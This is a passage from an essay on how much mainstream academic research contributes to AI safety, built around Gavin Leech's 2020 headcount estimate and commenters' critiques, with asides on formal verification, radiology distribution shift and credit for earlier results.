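Safety researchers can also say that the older fields had useful ideas but weren't working on advanced AI, so the important work remained to be done. In 2020, Gavin Leech tried to estimate how much academics were contributing to AI safety anyway. He counted work on AI capabilities that also makes current systems safer, and work on current safety that would also help with much more capable systems:

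relevant share = *C* × *a* × *b* + *S* × *b*.

Here *C* and *S* are the shares of academic AI research devoted to capabilities and to current safety, *a* is the part of capabilities work that helps current safety, and *b* is the part of current safety work that helps in the long term. Leech put the number of academics working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000. If there are 90,000, and *C* is 90%, *S* and *a* are each 2% and *b* is 10% (these percentages are invented), the relevant share is 0.38%, or 342 people. Leech discounted their work by 80% because they weren't aiming at the problem, which leaves the equivalent of 68 people. By comparison, he knew of 37 full-time researchers among those who had posted on the AI Alignment Forum since late 2018.

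He concluded that the academic contribution was at least the same order of magnitude as the safety community's own, though he had little confidence in the exact figures. One commenter gave him about a 30% chance of being roughly right. This commenter guessed that the community did 70% of the work by value, and thought that people trying to do something else would rarely help with the core problems. Another could imagine a discount of 10% or 98%. At 98%, the 342 people count as only seven, so the conclusion depends on a discount that nobody has measured.

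The comments on particular fields are more useful. One concerned formal verification, which *Alignment Gaps* recommends to interpretability researchers. Engineers use it to prove that a program meets a specification, such as never setting a pump above a certain speed. The commenter pointed out that nobody can yet write a formal specification of "doesn't manipulate us", so safety researchers have to work out what to prove before they can use the older methods. For distribution shift, though, there is already practical work that someone worried about more capable systems could learn from. A commenter who was installing AI systems in hospital radiology clinics had to build extra models to spot unusual images and check that each scan showed the right body part.

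Leech's discount applies to a field's whole output, because most of it will be irrelevant to advanced AI, but that is no reason to discount a particular result that turns out to be relevant. Good's theorem and Bainbridge's findings both bear on the Off-Switch Game, though Good and Bainbridge were writing about other things. Credit doesn't depend on what the earlier authors had in mind. For example, a 1981 paper answers one of the Erdős problems in an offhand remark, apparently without its authors realising, but Feng and colleagues listed their own solution as a rediscovery and claimed no novelty for it.
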